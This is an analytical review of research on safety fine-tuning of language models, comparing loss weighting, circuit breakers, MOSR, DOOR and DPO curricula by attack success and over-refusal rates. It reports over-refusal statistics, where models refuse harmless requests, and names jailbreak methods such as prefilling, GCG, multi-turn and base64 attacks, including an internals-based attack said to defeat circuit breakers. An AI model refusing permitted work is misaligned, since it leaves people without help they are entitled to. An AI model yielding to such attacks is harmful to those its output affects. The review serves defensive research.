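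No published study seems to have measured whether hard attacks have a larger inner product than easy ones. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues divided their harmful prompts by difficulty. The nearest attempt, *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), weights harmful examples by how similar their embeddings are to those of over-refused prompts, which measures similarity in meaning rather than in gradients. Measuring the inner products would take little compute because it requires no training. Gupta and colleagues' jailbreaks already have difficulty scores, so researchers could compute average gradients for the hard and easy ones and compare their inner products with d on harmless role-plays.

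Even a clear answer might not predict what happens when a developer changes the weights. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by a related first-order estimate of their effect on abstention (how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions). They took the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, doubled their weight or deleted them, and retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the estimate predicted. Other weights didn't produce a steady relationship between weight and effect either.

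Weighting hard attacks may have more predictable effects, since the attacks share a target behaviour and their gradients should add up instead of cancelling. But Luo and colleagues got much larger and more reliable changes by rewriting the responses to the same prompts, and they saw the same contrast for safety refusals. For a developer with a set of hard jailbreaks, the wording of the target responses may therefore matter more than the weight on each example.

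## Changing the loss weight of harmful examples

Changing the loss weight of all the harmful examples in a safety dataset has a clearer effect than changing it for a small share of examples, as Luo and colleagues did.

### Less weight on every harmful example

Chen and colleagues tested changing the loss weight of harmful examples as an alternative to their gradient projection. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline harmless prompts as before, but multiplied the loss on the harmful ones by 1, 0.75 or 0.5, which made them 40%, 33% or 25% of the total weight. In the table, the first five columns of figures give the percentage of harmless prompts answered. The last two give the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts, 100 from JailbreakBench and 516 from four other safety tests.

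| Harmful weight | XSTest | Hard OR-Bench | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8 | 66.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 96 | 97.9 |
| 0.75 | 90.2 | 67.6 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 91 | 93.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.8 | 68.6 | 92.1 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 86 | 87.8 |

Halving the weight cut average over-refusal only from 14.5% to 12.5%, while unsafe responses rose from 15 to 77 out of 616. Under the bell-curve model, loosening the refusal threshold enough to cause 77 unsafe responses should have cut over-refusal to about 3%. The trained model evidently became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

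This is likely because the harmful examples were mainly preserving refusals the model already had. Before this fine-tuning, Llama 2 responded safely to 99.8% of the 516 prompts. Training on helpful answers tends to weaken such behaviour, and harmful examples do less to counteract this when they carry less weight.

Chen and colleagues gave every harmful example the same weight, so their experiment concerns the amount of training on harmful examples. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 removed four fifths of the unsafe responses and increased over-refusal by 2 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 would probably be a worse tradeoff, since only 15 unsafe responses remain, but they did not test weights above 1.

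### Circuit breakers

A more selective rule reduces the weight of only the attacks that most resemble harmless requests. It builds on circuit breakers, a method that changes a model's internal activity instead of teaching it a particular response. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that a model trained to refuse can still produce harmful text once an attacker gets past the refusal. They therefore trained the model to disrupt the activity that produces such text, whatever the prompt.

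The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Let r₀(x) be the original model's internal activity on a text x, and r(x) the activity of the model in training. The method uses two losses:

erase loss = max(0, cos(r₀(x), r(x))), for harmful texts

retain loss = ‖r₀(x) − r(x)‖, for texts on which the model should not change

The cosine is 1 when the two activities point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training on the erase loss turns the harmful activity away from its original direction until the two are at right angles. The loss is then zero and the example has no further effect, so training already concentrates on the harmful texts that have not reached this point. During training, the weight on the erase loss falls by half, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to the same level.

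Llama 3 would refuse most harmful requests before reaching any harmful activity, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. For the retain loss, they used ordinary conversations, refusals of harmful requests, and XSTest. Circuit-breaker models were therefore trained on the XSTest questions, which makes their refusal rate on XSTest a poor measure of their over-refusal.

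Average attack success over ten conditions fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, with almost no change in scores on general tests. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later reported 100% attack success after improving an attack that alters the numerical form of the input. This attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result is little evidence about users who can only type prompts, but it shows that the harmful abilities were still there.

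### What a probe finds in over-refused prompts

Circuit breakers apply the same erase loss to every harmful text. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that this causes over-refusal, because some harmful texts produce nearly the same internal activity as harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues first looked for such an overlap in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they took 100 harmful prompts that it refused and 100 harmless prompts that it answered, all from WildJailbreak, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt. They trained probes on 70% of these recordings to tell the two groups apart, and the probes were highly accurate on the other 30% at many layers. They then ran the probes on 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model had refused,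 and the probes classified them as harmful.

They also translated Llama 3's activity at each layer into the highest-scoring words. Harmless prompts gave words such as "sure" and "glad", harmful prompts gave words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and over-refused prompts gave a mixture.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model perceives over-refused prompts as harmful, but their probe may have detected only whether the model was about to refuse. In the training data they selected, the model had refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one. Such a probe would therefore have scored just as well, and it would also have flagged the over-refused prompts. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training a classifier directly on harmful and borderline harmless prompts. Its success at a middle layer suggests that Llama 2 7B, at least, retains some information about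 the difference between the two.

Over-refusal and the refusal of harmful requests seem to share some mechanisms. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, report that removing a single general refusal direction from a model's activations corrects over-refusal only incidentally and also disrupts the model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Less weight on attacks that resemble over-refused requests

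To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues average the original model's activity over 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench. For each harmful text i in a training batch they compute sᵢ, the cosine similarity between its activity and that average. The weight is then a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ / T)

The temperature T sets how much the weights differ. Suppose a batch has two attacks with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, and T is 0.5. The exponentials are exp(−1.8) = 0.165 and exp(−1.0) = 0.368, so the weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. The attack that looks less like an over-refused request counts more than twice as much as the other.

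An attack with high similarity is often hard in the sense that a small change would make it harmless. The rule therefore tends to give borderline cases less weight, the opposite of what a developer who wanted to concentrate on them would do. It may not reduce the weight on long role-play jailbreaks, though. OR-Bench consists of plain, fairly short requests, so a role-play would probably have a low similarity and a high weight. That could increase refusals of harmless role-plays, but Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless role-plays separately.

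MOSR also changes the refusals in the retain data. Each refusal comes after the opening words of a harmful answer instead of directly after the harmful prompt. This is meant to make the model less likely to refuse from its first word, before it has taken the full request into account.

The table compares MOSR with circuit breakers. Attack success is the mean of two averages, one over six attacks that need only text access and one over three that need access to the model's internals. Over-refusal is the average over PHTest, the hard OR-Bench prompts and a third test, FalseReject.

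| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 18.0% | 45.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 8.9% | 46.6% |
| MOSR | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 46.5% | 19.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 9.5% | 36.5% |
| MOSR | 8.3% | 28.8% |

Another version of the paper, with "Representation Intervention" in its title, gives slightly different results for Llama 3. In that version, MOSR has 8.6% attack success and 25.4% over-refusal, compared with 7.5% and 45.2% for circuit breakers. The small difference in safety is therefore unreliable, but the difference in over-refusal is large in both versions.

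MOSR's safety results were mixed compared with those of circuit breakers. It did much better on requests hidden in computer code or in base64, a way of encoding text. On Llama 3, it did worse on four of the other seven attacks, which succeeded 8.0% of the time on average, against about 5.5% for circuit breakers. Part of the fall in over-refusal could therefore come from a looser threshold for refusing. But under the bell-curve model, loosening the circuit-breaker threshold until those four attacks also averaged 8.0% would still leave over-refusal at about 39%, well above MOSR's 26%. So on Llama 3, MOSR probably does separate harmful from harmless requests better than circuit breakers.

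The way Zhang and colleagues counted refusals may make their result look better than it is. They searched responses for phrases such as "I apologize" and counted repeated gibberish as a refusal, but a confused answer could still count as a normal one. Their search would count their own example of success as normal, even though the model, asked about tax loopholes, introduces its list of loopholes as a list of ways to learn about anti-counterfeiting measures in money.

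Using OR-Bench both to set the weights and to test the model is a smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts at random from a set of 80,000, so only a dozen or so should also be in the hard subset used for testing. They used the 1,000 prompts only to compute an average and did not train the model to answer them. Llama 3's over-refusal also fell on the other two tests, from 17.7% to 11.0% on PHTest and from 47.4% to 26.1% on FalseReject.

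### Did the selection of attacks cause the improvement?

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with only the weights or only the harmful openings. The next table shows attack success averaged over the WildGuard test and HarmBench, and over-refusal averaged over the same three tests as before. The d′ values come from these averages, so they are only a rough guide to discrimination.

| Training | Llama 3: attack success | Over-refusal | d′ | Mistral: attack success | Over-refusal | d′ |
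|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 9.0% | 46.6% | 1.4 | 7.7% | 36.5% | 1.8 |
| Weights only | 11.2% | 32.2% | 1.7 | 17.9% | 22.0% | 1.7 |
| Harmful openings only | 11.9% | 39.8% | 1.4 | 15.6% | 21.7% | 1.8 |
| Both | 9.7% | 26.3% | 1.9 | 11.4% | 28.8% | 1.8 |

On Mistral, each change made the model less strict without improving its discrimination (d′). Changing the weights alone cut over-refusal by about 15 points but more than doubled attack success. The Llama 3 results are more encouraging, because d′ rose with the weights alone and rose further with both changes.

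Even on Llama 3, the benefit may have little to do with which attacks got less weight. The formula for the weighted erase loss in the paper is

erase loss = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, cos(r₀(xᵢ), r(xᵢ)))

where n is the number of harmful texts in the batch. The weights already add up to 1, so dividing by n as well shrinks the whole erase term. In the example with two attacks, the weights of 0.31 and 0.69 become 0.155 and 0.345, whereas the unweighted loss gives each attack 0.5. Even the favoured attack therefore counts for less than before. With Zhang and colleagues' batch size of 4, the erase term would have about a quarter of its usual weight relative to the retain term. The paper does not link to any code that would show whether the program also does this.

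The temperature experiments indirectly test whether selection is what helps. The weights differ sharply between attacks at a low temperature and are almost equal at a high one. The second column shows the weights for the two attacks in the example. If selection is what helps, its benefit should fade as the temperature rises. All these runs used the weights without the harmful openings.

| T | Weights | Llama 3: attack success | Over-refusal | d′ | Mistral: attack success | Over-refusal | d′ |
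|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Equal | 9.0% | 46.6% | 1.4 | 7.7% | 36.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.02, 0.98 | 3.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 | 13.5% | 27.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.31, 0.69 | 5.6% | 40.1% | 1.8 | 13.8% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.60 | 6.5% | 35.3% | 1.9 | 21.0% | 25.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.55 | 11.2% | 32.2% | 1.7 | 29.2% | 20.3% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.48, 0.52 | 3.5% | 44.2% | 2.0 | 17.9% | 22.0% | 1.7 |

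The benefit persists when the weights are nearly equal. On Llama 3, d′ was above the unweighted figure at every temperature and highest at T = 4, where one attack can count at most 1.65 times as much as another. On Mistral, nearly equal weights still cut over-refusal from 36.5% to 22.0% and more than doubled attack success, as a smaller erase term would be expected to do. On both models, something that affects all attacks alike seems to explain the results better than the selection of hard attacks.

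The results also look noisy. Going from T = 2 to T = 4 hardly changes the weights, but it raised Llama 3's over-refusal by 12 points and cut its attack success by two thirds. Zhang and colleagues give standard deviations for general abilities but not for over-refusal or attack success, so random variation between training runs could be as large as many of the differences in the table. A direct test would compare their weights with equal weights that have the same total, using several training runs for each.

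### More weight on the words that begin a refusal

Weights can also vary within a single response. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) give more weight to tokens such as "cannot" that turn a response into a refusal. Their method is meant to improve on direct preference optimization (DPO), which already weights training pairs by difficulty.

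For each harmful prompt, DPO compares a refusal with a harmful answer. Let a be the refusal's probability divided by its probability under the starting model, and b the same ratio for the harmful answer. The size of a training step on the pair is proportional to

b^β / (a^β + b^β)

where β is a constant. At the start a and b are both 1, so this weight is 0.5. Suppose training has made the refusal 16 times more probable and the harmful answer 16 times less probable. With β = 0.5, as in these experiments, the weight is 0.25 / (4 + 0.25), or about 0.06. Pairs the model has already learned to separate therefore count for little, much as easy examples do under focal loss. Zhao and colleagues see this as a flaw for safety training, because DPO stops reinforcing a refusal once it is well ahead of the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still improbable in itself.

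Their alternative, DOOR, trains on the refusal and the harmful answer separately:

loss = −log p(refusal | x, opening of harmful answer) − (2/β) · log σ(−β log b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The first term trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to comply, using compliant openings of random length. The second makes the harmful answer less probable, and its effect weakens as b decreases. Only the second term keeps a weight that depends on progress relative to the starting model.

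W-DOOR, the weighted version, multiplies the loss on each refusal token by

vₜ = (p_safe(yₜ) / p_start(yₜ))^(1/τ)

where p_safe is the token's probability under a model trained with DPO, p_start is its probability under the starting model, and τ is 5. If the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and the starting model gives it 0.1, the ratio is 8 and the weight is about 1.5. A token that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1. The weights are mild, since a ratio of 32 is needed to double a token's weight. They also stay fixed during training, whereas a focal weight falls as the model improves.

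Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary instructions. In the table, prefilling means the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and GCG is an automated attack that appends gibberish to the prompt. Multi-turn attacks lead up to the harmful request over several messages. Each cell gives the percentage for Llama, then Gemma.

| Training | Prefilling success | GCG success | Multi-turn success | XSTest refused |
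|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7, 34.6 | 30.7, 19.0 | 52.1, 55.4 | 40.9, 42.2 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 7.1, 1.0 | 14.3, 15.6 | 51.1, 50.5 | 39.6, 40.0 |
| DPO | 21.0, 6.0 | 13.3, 14.8 | 52.1, 44.6 | 45.6, 43.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5, 0.9 | 9.3, 10.6 | 48.9, 52.5 | 40.7, 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4, 0.5 | 9.3, 10.3 | 44.7, 34.7 | 44.0, 44.0 |

Compared with DOOR, the token weights made prefilling attacks somewhat less successful and had almost no effect on GCG. The one large gain was against multi-turn attacks on Gemma, while on Llama the multi-turn gain was only four of 94 conversations. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against a circuit-breaker version of Llama, far less often than with either method, but prefilling succeeded against it 33.8% of the time. Zou and colleagues reported 3.3% for prefilling, using different prompts and a different judge.

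DOOR and W-DOOR use the same training examples, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weights better than a comparison with DPO would. But the token weights don't have to average 1, so W-DOOR may also have changed the total weight on refusals. Other temperatures and another weighting formula gave similar protection against prefilling, which suggests that the exact weights matter little.

The token weights seem to have increased over-refusal by more than 3 points on both models (last column). Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Because the harmful openings have random lengths, some contain only harmless words, such as "Step 1". A model trained to switch to a refusal after those words could learn to do so in harmless answers too. The words would then be a refusal trigger like those Xue and colleagues described, but in the response rather than the prompt.

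However, the refusal rates in this column appear to include correct refusals of harmful questions, so they probably don't measure over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues describe the test as 350 safe questions from XSTest, but XSTest has only 250 harmless questions, plus 200 harmful ones. Every refusal rate they report matches a whole number of refusals out of 450. DOOR's 40.7%, for example, is 183 out of 450, and no whole number out of 250 or 350 rounds to it. Including the harmful questions would also explain why the original Llama 3 8B refused 40.9% here, when Hasan and Biswas found that it refused only 4.22% of the harmless ones.

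If so, a perfect model would score 44.4% on this test, and W-DOOR's 44.0% could be an improvement on DOOR's 40.7%. W-DOOR led to 15 more refusals than DOOR on each model. Over-refusal rose by 6 points if all 15 were of harmless questions, and did not rise if all were of harmful ones. The same doubt applies to Zhao and colleagues' finding that over-refusal fell during longer training while resistance to attacks improved, since the model may have refused fewer of the harmful questions. Counting refusals of the 250 harmless questions separately would settle both points without new training.

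## Ordering and filtering preference pairs by difficulty

Direct preference optimization (DPO) already gives more weight to hard examples, meaning pairs of responses that the model has not yet learned to rank correctly. Some researchers also sort the pairs by difficulty or remove the hardest ones. Most of this work aims to improve general answers, but one set of experiments applies these methods to refusals.

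### The weight inside DPO

Zhao and colleagues criticised DPO's weight because it fades once the model has learned a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who introduced the method, define it in a form equivalent to

weight = σ(−M), where M = β log a − β log b

As before, a and b are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses relative to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The margin M grows as the model favours the preferred response more. At a margin of −2, the model has moved towards the wrong response and the weight is 0.88. The weight is 0.50 at 0 and 0.12 at 2, so a pair at −2 counts about seven times as much as a pair at 2. Any classifier with an ordinary logistic loss puts the same emphasis on hard examples, which is much milder than the emphasis from focal loss. Rafailov and colleagues found that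 a model could degenerate if they left the weight out.

Every pair starts with a margin of 0, so at first a jailbreak that always works gets the same weight as a request the model always refuses. The weight therefore reflects how much the model has learned about a pair since training began, not how badly it handled the pair beforehand.

The weight can also limit over-refusal if the data includes harmless prompts for which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. When the model drifts towards refusing such a prompt, the margin falls below zero and the pair's weight rises. DPO has no such correction if the data contains only harmful prompts.

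The difficulty of a preference pair is distinct from the difficulty of the attack it contains. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured the complexity of prompts separately from how easily a judge could tell the two responses apart. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.12 on one general dataset and 0.08 on another. A long role-play jailbreak can be a complex prompt and still produce an easy pair, because a refusal is easy to tell apart from a page of harmful instructions.

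### Safety training from easy pairs to hard ones

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether DPO works better for safety when the preference pairs are ordered from easy to hard. They used versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that other developers had modified to remove refusals, so the models had to learn to refuse from the new data.

Their dataset, PiKacHHU, is a cleaned combination of two popular collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response was safe and kept only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators marked the safer response as preferred even when both were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because the labels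 reflected helpfulness more than safety.

Inverted pairs, in which an unsafe response is preferred to a safe one, make up only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.8% of HH-RLHF, judging by the percentages Kumar and colleagues report, although they call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels effectively inverted. Most of the discarded pairs had two unsafe responses or two safe ones. A developer who mined for hard examples would still tend to collect the inverted pairs. The cleaning may also have removed many harmless prompts, which tend to have two safe responses. Only 10.6% of the remaining prompts fell into the category "other / not clearly harmful".

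To score a pair's difficulty, the researchers sampled one response from the starting model and compared it with the two responses in the pair. A small language model turned each response into a vector, and the score was

score = cos(own response, safe response) − cos(own response, unsafe response)

If the model's own response has a similarity of 0.3 to the safe response and 0.7 to the unsafe one, the score is −0.4 and the pair is hard. The score may partly measure style. The starting models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the test prompts, so their responses were usually full answers. A safe response that discusses the topic at length probably resembles a full answer more than a one-line refusal does, so many pairs with one-line refusals would be among the hardest.

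The method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by this score and splits them into three equal stages. Within a stage, it draws only from the easiest share c(t) of the pairs, which grows according to a square-root schedule:

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) · t/T + c₀²)

Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps in the stage and c₀ is 0.01. A quarter of the way through a stage, the model trains on the easier half of that stage's pairs. Halfway through, it trains on the easiest 71%, and by the end it trains on all of them.

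After each of the first two stages, the current model becomes the new reference. This resets every margin to zero, so a pair with a margin of 2 goes from a weight of 0.12 back to 0.50. Reference updates therefore let DPO move the model further from its starting point, regardless of the order of the pairs.

### How much of the gain comes from order

On three sets of harmful prompts unlike the training data, Staged-Competence reduced the average rate of harmful responses to 9.9%, from 23.5% with standard DPO. It also reduced the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks to 20.9%, from 37.4%. Kumar and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. The table gives each model's percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the three sets, and the average success rate of two of the attacks, prefilling and GCG.

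| Training | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Yi | Average | Two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 | 34.6 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 29.9 |
| Square-root schedule, one stage | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 23.9 |
| Three stages with reference updates, random order within each | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 15.7 |

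The square-root schedule made the largest difference. It cut harmful responses by 9.6 points on its own and by 9.2 points when added to the three stages, in either case about 70% of the full 13.6-point improvement. The stages and reference updates together cut harmful responses by 4.5 points without the schedule and by 4.0 points when added to it.

The reference updates may account for little of that smaller gain. The stages also run from easy to hard, and a fixed easy-to-hard order with no updates did almost as well (19.3%, against 19.1% for the staged version). Separating the effect of the updates from that of the ordering would require a run with reference updates between stages of randomly chosen pairs. The updates seemed to help more against the two attacks, which succeeded 27.2% of the time against the staged version and 29.9% against the fixed order.

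The square-root schedule also changes how often each pair is drawn. Let d be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If the program draws evenly from the eligible pairs, each pair gets about 2(1 − d) times the average number of draws, because harder pairs become eligible later. In the one-stage version, the easier half of the data then gets 75% of the training and the hardest quarter only 6%. Staged-Competence also favors easier pairs within each stage, but the hardest third of the data still gets a third of the training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training less on hard pairs. Drawing pairs with the same frequencies but in random order would test this.

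Only the fixed order clearly isolates the effect of ordering, and it accounts for 4.2 points, less than a third of the improvement. Most of the schedule's advantage comes from Qwen3, while on Llama 3 the fixed order did slightly better.

Kumar and colleagues used only random order or some form of easy-to-hard order, so their results can't show whether the hardest-first order in Gupta and colleagues' experiment contributed to over-refusal. Outside safety, *mR3* (2025) compares easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders for training reward models and reports that easy-to-hard gave the best results on validation data.

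Staged-Competence seems to have increased the models' confidence more than their accuracy at ranking responses. The gap between the log probabilities of safe and unsafe responses was about 2.5 times as large as under standard DPO, but the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points, from between 84% and 89%. Ranking accuracy measures how well a model separates two responses to the same prompt, not how well it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

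### Why over-refusal stayed near zero

Staged-Competence hardly changed over-refusal on XSTest compared with standard DPO. The rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3% on Llama 3, stayed at 0.0% on Qwen3, and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% on Yi. Kumar and colleagues do not report over-refusal for the other training methods.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of ordering, because the models were still fairly permissive. After Staged-Competence, the Llama 3 model gave harmful responses to 13.9% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts. It could become much stricter before it refused a harmless question about killing a Python process. When nearly every score is zero, even a large difference between two training methods may not show up, and a single question out of 250 changes a score by 0.4 points.

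A model that starts without refusals can still learn to over-refuse. Xue and colleagues' modified Llama 3 model also started without refusals, but training on refusals alone made it refuse nearly all harmless prompts that resembled the training data. The low XSTest scores therefore suggest that DPO on several thousand pairs can restore much of a model's safety without severe over-refusal, at least on plain questions.

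XSTest also contains no benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, so it would miss the kind of over-refusal that Jiang and colleagues found after training on jailbreaks alone.

A breakdown by topic suggests that Staged-Competence may increase over-refusal on borderline requests. GPT-4o-mini sorted the unfamiliar test prompts into categories, and Staged-Competence cut the share of responses judged harmful from 51.8% to 32.1% even in the "other / not clearly harmful" category. For requests for professional advice, such as medical or legal questions, the share fell from 42.3% to 18.7%. If the models refused these requests, some users would reasonably call that over-refusal. The models may instead have given safer answers, and the published figures do not show which happened.

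A better test would start from models that already refuse. Kumar and colleagues also trained the original versions of all three models, with their safety training intact. The largest change was on Llama 3, where harmful responses on one set of prompts fell from 6.7% with standard DPO to 3.8% with Staged-Competence. They do not report XSTest results for these models, although over-refusal would have been much easier to detect in them.

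### Dropping the hardest pairs

The schedule's light use of hard pairs may itself be an advantage, according to an earlier study of general preference data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some pairs are too hard for a given model and make it worse. To find these pairs, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its validation loss on each pair in the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses. A high loss means that a model fails to rank the pair correctly even after training on similar ones.

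One study trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on preference pairs in three ways: in random order, from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs in random order. In the easy-to-hard runs, performance rose at first, then fell as training reached the hardest pairs. Training on only the easy pairs in random order did about as well as the easy-to-hard runs had done by the same point, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order.

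Removing the hardest half of the UltraFeedback dataset raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of general instructions from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers, which the method tends to produce. Adjusting for length reduced Llama 3's gain from about 10 percentage points to 7.

The best amount of hard data depended on model size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on pairs sorted from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to each model's performance during training. (Their introduction gives the middle size as 8 billion.) Performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the smallest model, 71% for the middle one and 81% for the largest. Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs.

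Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that the same may be true of refusals. But Kumar and colleagues found that the advantage of Staged-Competence grew with model size, from 1.6 points on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 13 points at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. If the method worked by protecting models from pairs beyond their capacity, it should have helped the smallest model most. This is weak evidence against the capacity explanation, because they ran each size only once and standard DPO left the smallest model with few harmful responses to remove.

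Wrong labels could also explain why the hardest pairs do damage. Gao and colleagues judged the very hardest pairs likely to be mislabelled. In one, the preferred response to a multiple-choice question was a rambling speech about the World Cup, and the rejected one was "Yes." But reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. Reversing a whole group of labels helps only if most of them are wrong, so this test could not detect a group in which, say, a fifth were wrong. When the researchers reversed only the labels that a separate reward model disagreed with, the length-adjusted win rate rose by less than 1 point. So mislabelling probably isn't the main problem.

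Hard pairs can also teach skills that easy ones do not. Mistral 7B scored 14.5% on grade-school maths problems after training without the hardest half of the data, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Adding back a tenth of the data raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of difficult maths examples. They did not measure refusals, but a filter on safety data could similarly remove the borderline requests from which a model learns what not to refuse.

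### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute the margin M of each pair with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, then train a new model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. Validation loss is −log σ(M), so pairs with smaller margins have higher validation loss. The two methods therefore differ mainly in which model they use to rank the pairs and which end of the ranking they keep.

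The first four columns of figures give length-adjusted win rates after DPO. The last four give the percentage of safety pairs that a reward model ranked correctly after training on the same data.

| Dataset | Win rate: hardest 10% | Random 10% | Gao's method, 10% | All data | Safety: hardest 10% | Random 10% | Gao's method, 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 80.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
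| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 | 76.3 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 82.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 80.8 |

The hardest pairs beat a random selection of the same size every time. The comparison with Gao and colleagues' method is less fair, because they recommend keeping about half the data and found that keeping too little hurts results. Different pairs may also be hard for a strong, already trained model, and the new model may still be able to learn those pairs.

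Qi and colleagues justify their choice by the weight DPO gives each pair, which they say is largest when the margin is zero. That is true only if no margin is negative. Their ranking puts the most negative margins first, and in those pairs a well-trained model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, so wrong labels should be common among them. This may be why the method matched but did not beat the win rate from training on the full dataset on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors.

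The safety columns are the closest these later general studies come to testing refusal. They suggest that hard pairs can improve a reward model's safety judgement by 2.5 to 6.6 points over random pairs. But a reward model only scores responses, and Qi and colleagues give a single figure for all safety pairs, which doesn't show whether the model got better at preferring refusals to harmful answers or helpful answers to needless refusals.

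The choice of loss may matter as much as the choice of pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that DPO performed worse as the gap between the quality ratings of the two responses narrowed, possibly because DPO rewards only an increase in the preferred response's log probability relative to the rejected one's. If the log probability of the preferred response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 3, the loss still improves, even though the model has become less likely to give the preferred response. This is most likely when the two responses are similar, since pushing one down tends to push down the other.

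Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO for the clear pairs and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response for the close ones, which improved general answers. With safety data, the same change would stop DPO from making a good refusal less likely, but it would also remove the direct comparison with the rejected response. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects responses to harmless requests.

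### Clear pairs from difficult prompts

Developers who build safety data for DPO often discard pairs whose two responses are similarly safe. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a filter that drops these pairs, as well as pairs whose preferred response is unsafe. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers of this Japanese model family sampled several responses to each safety prompt and had a judge score them from 1 to 5. They paired the best response with the worst, and kept the pair if the best scored at least 4 and the worst scored at least 1 point lower.

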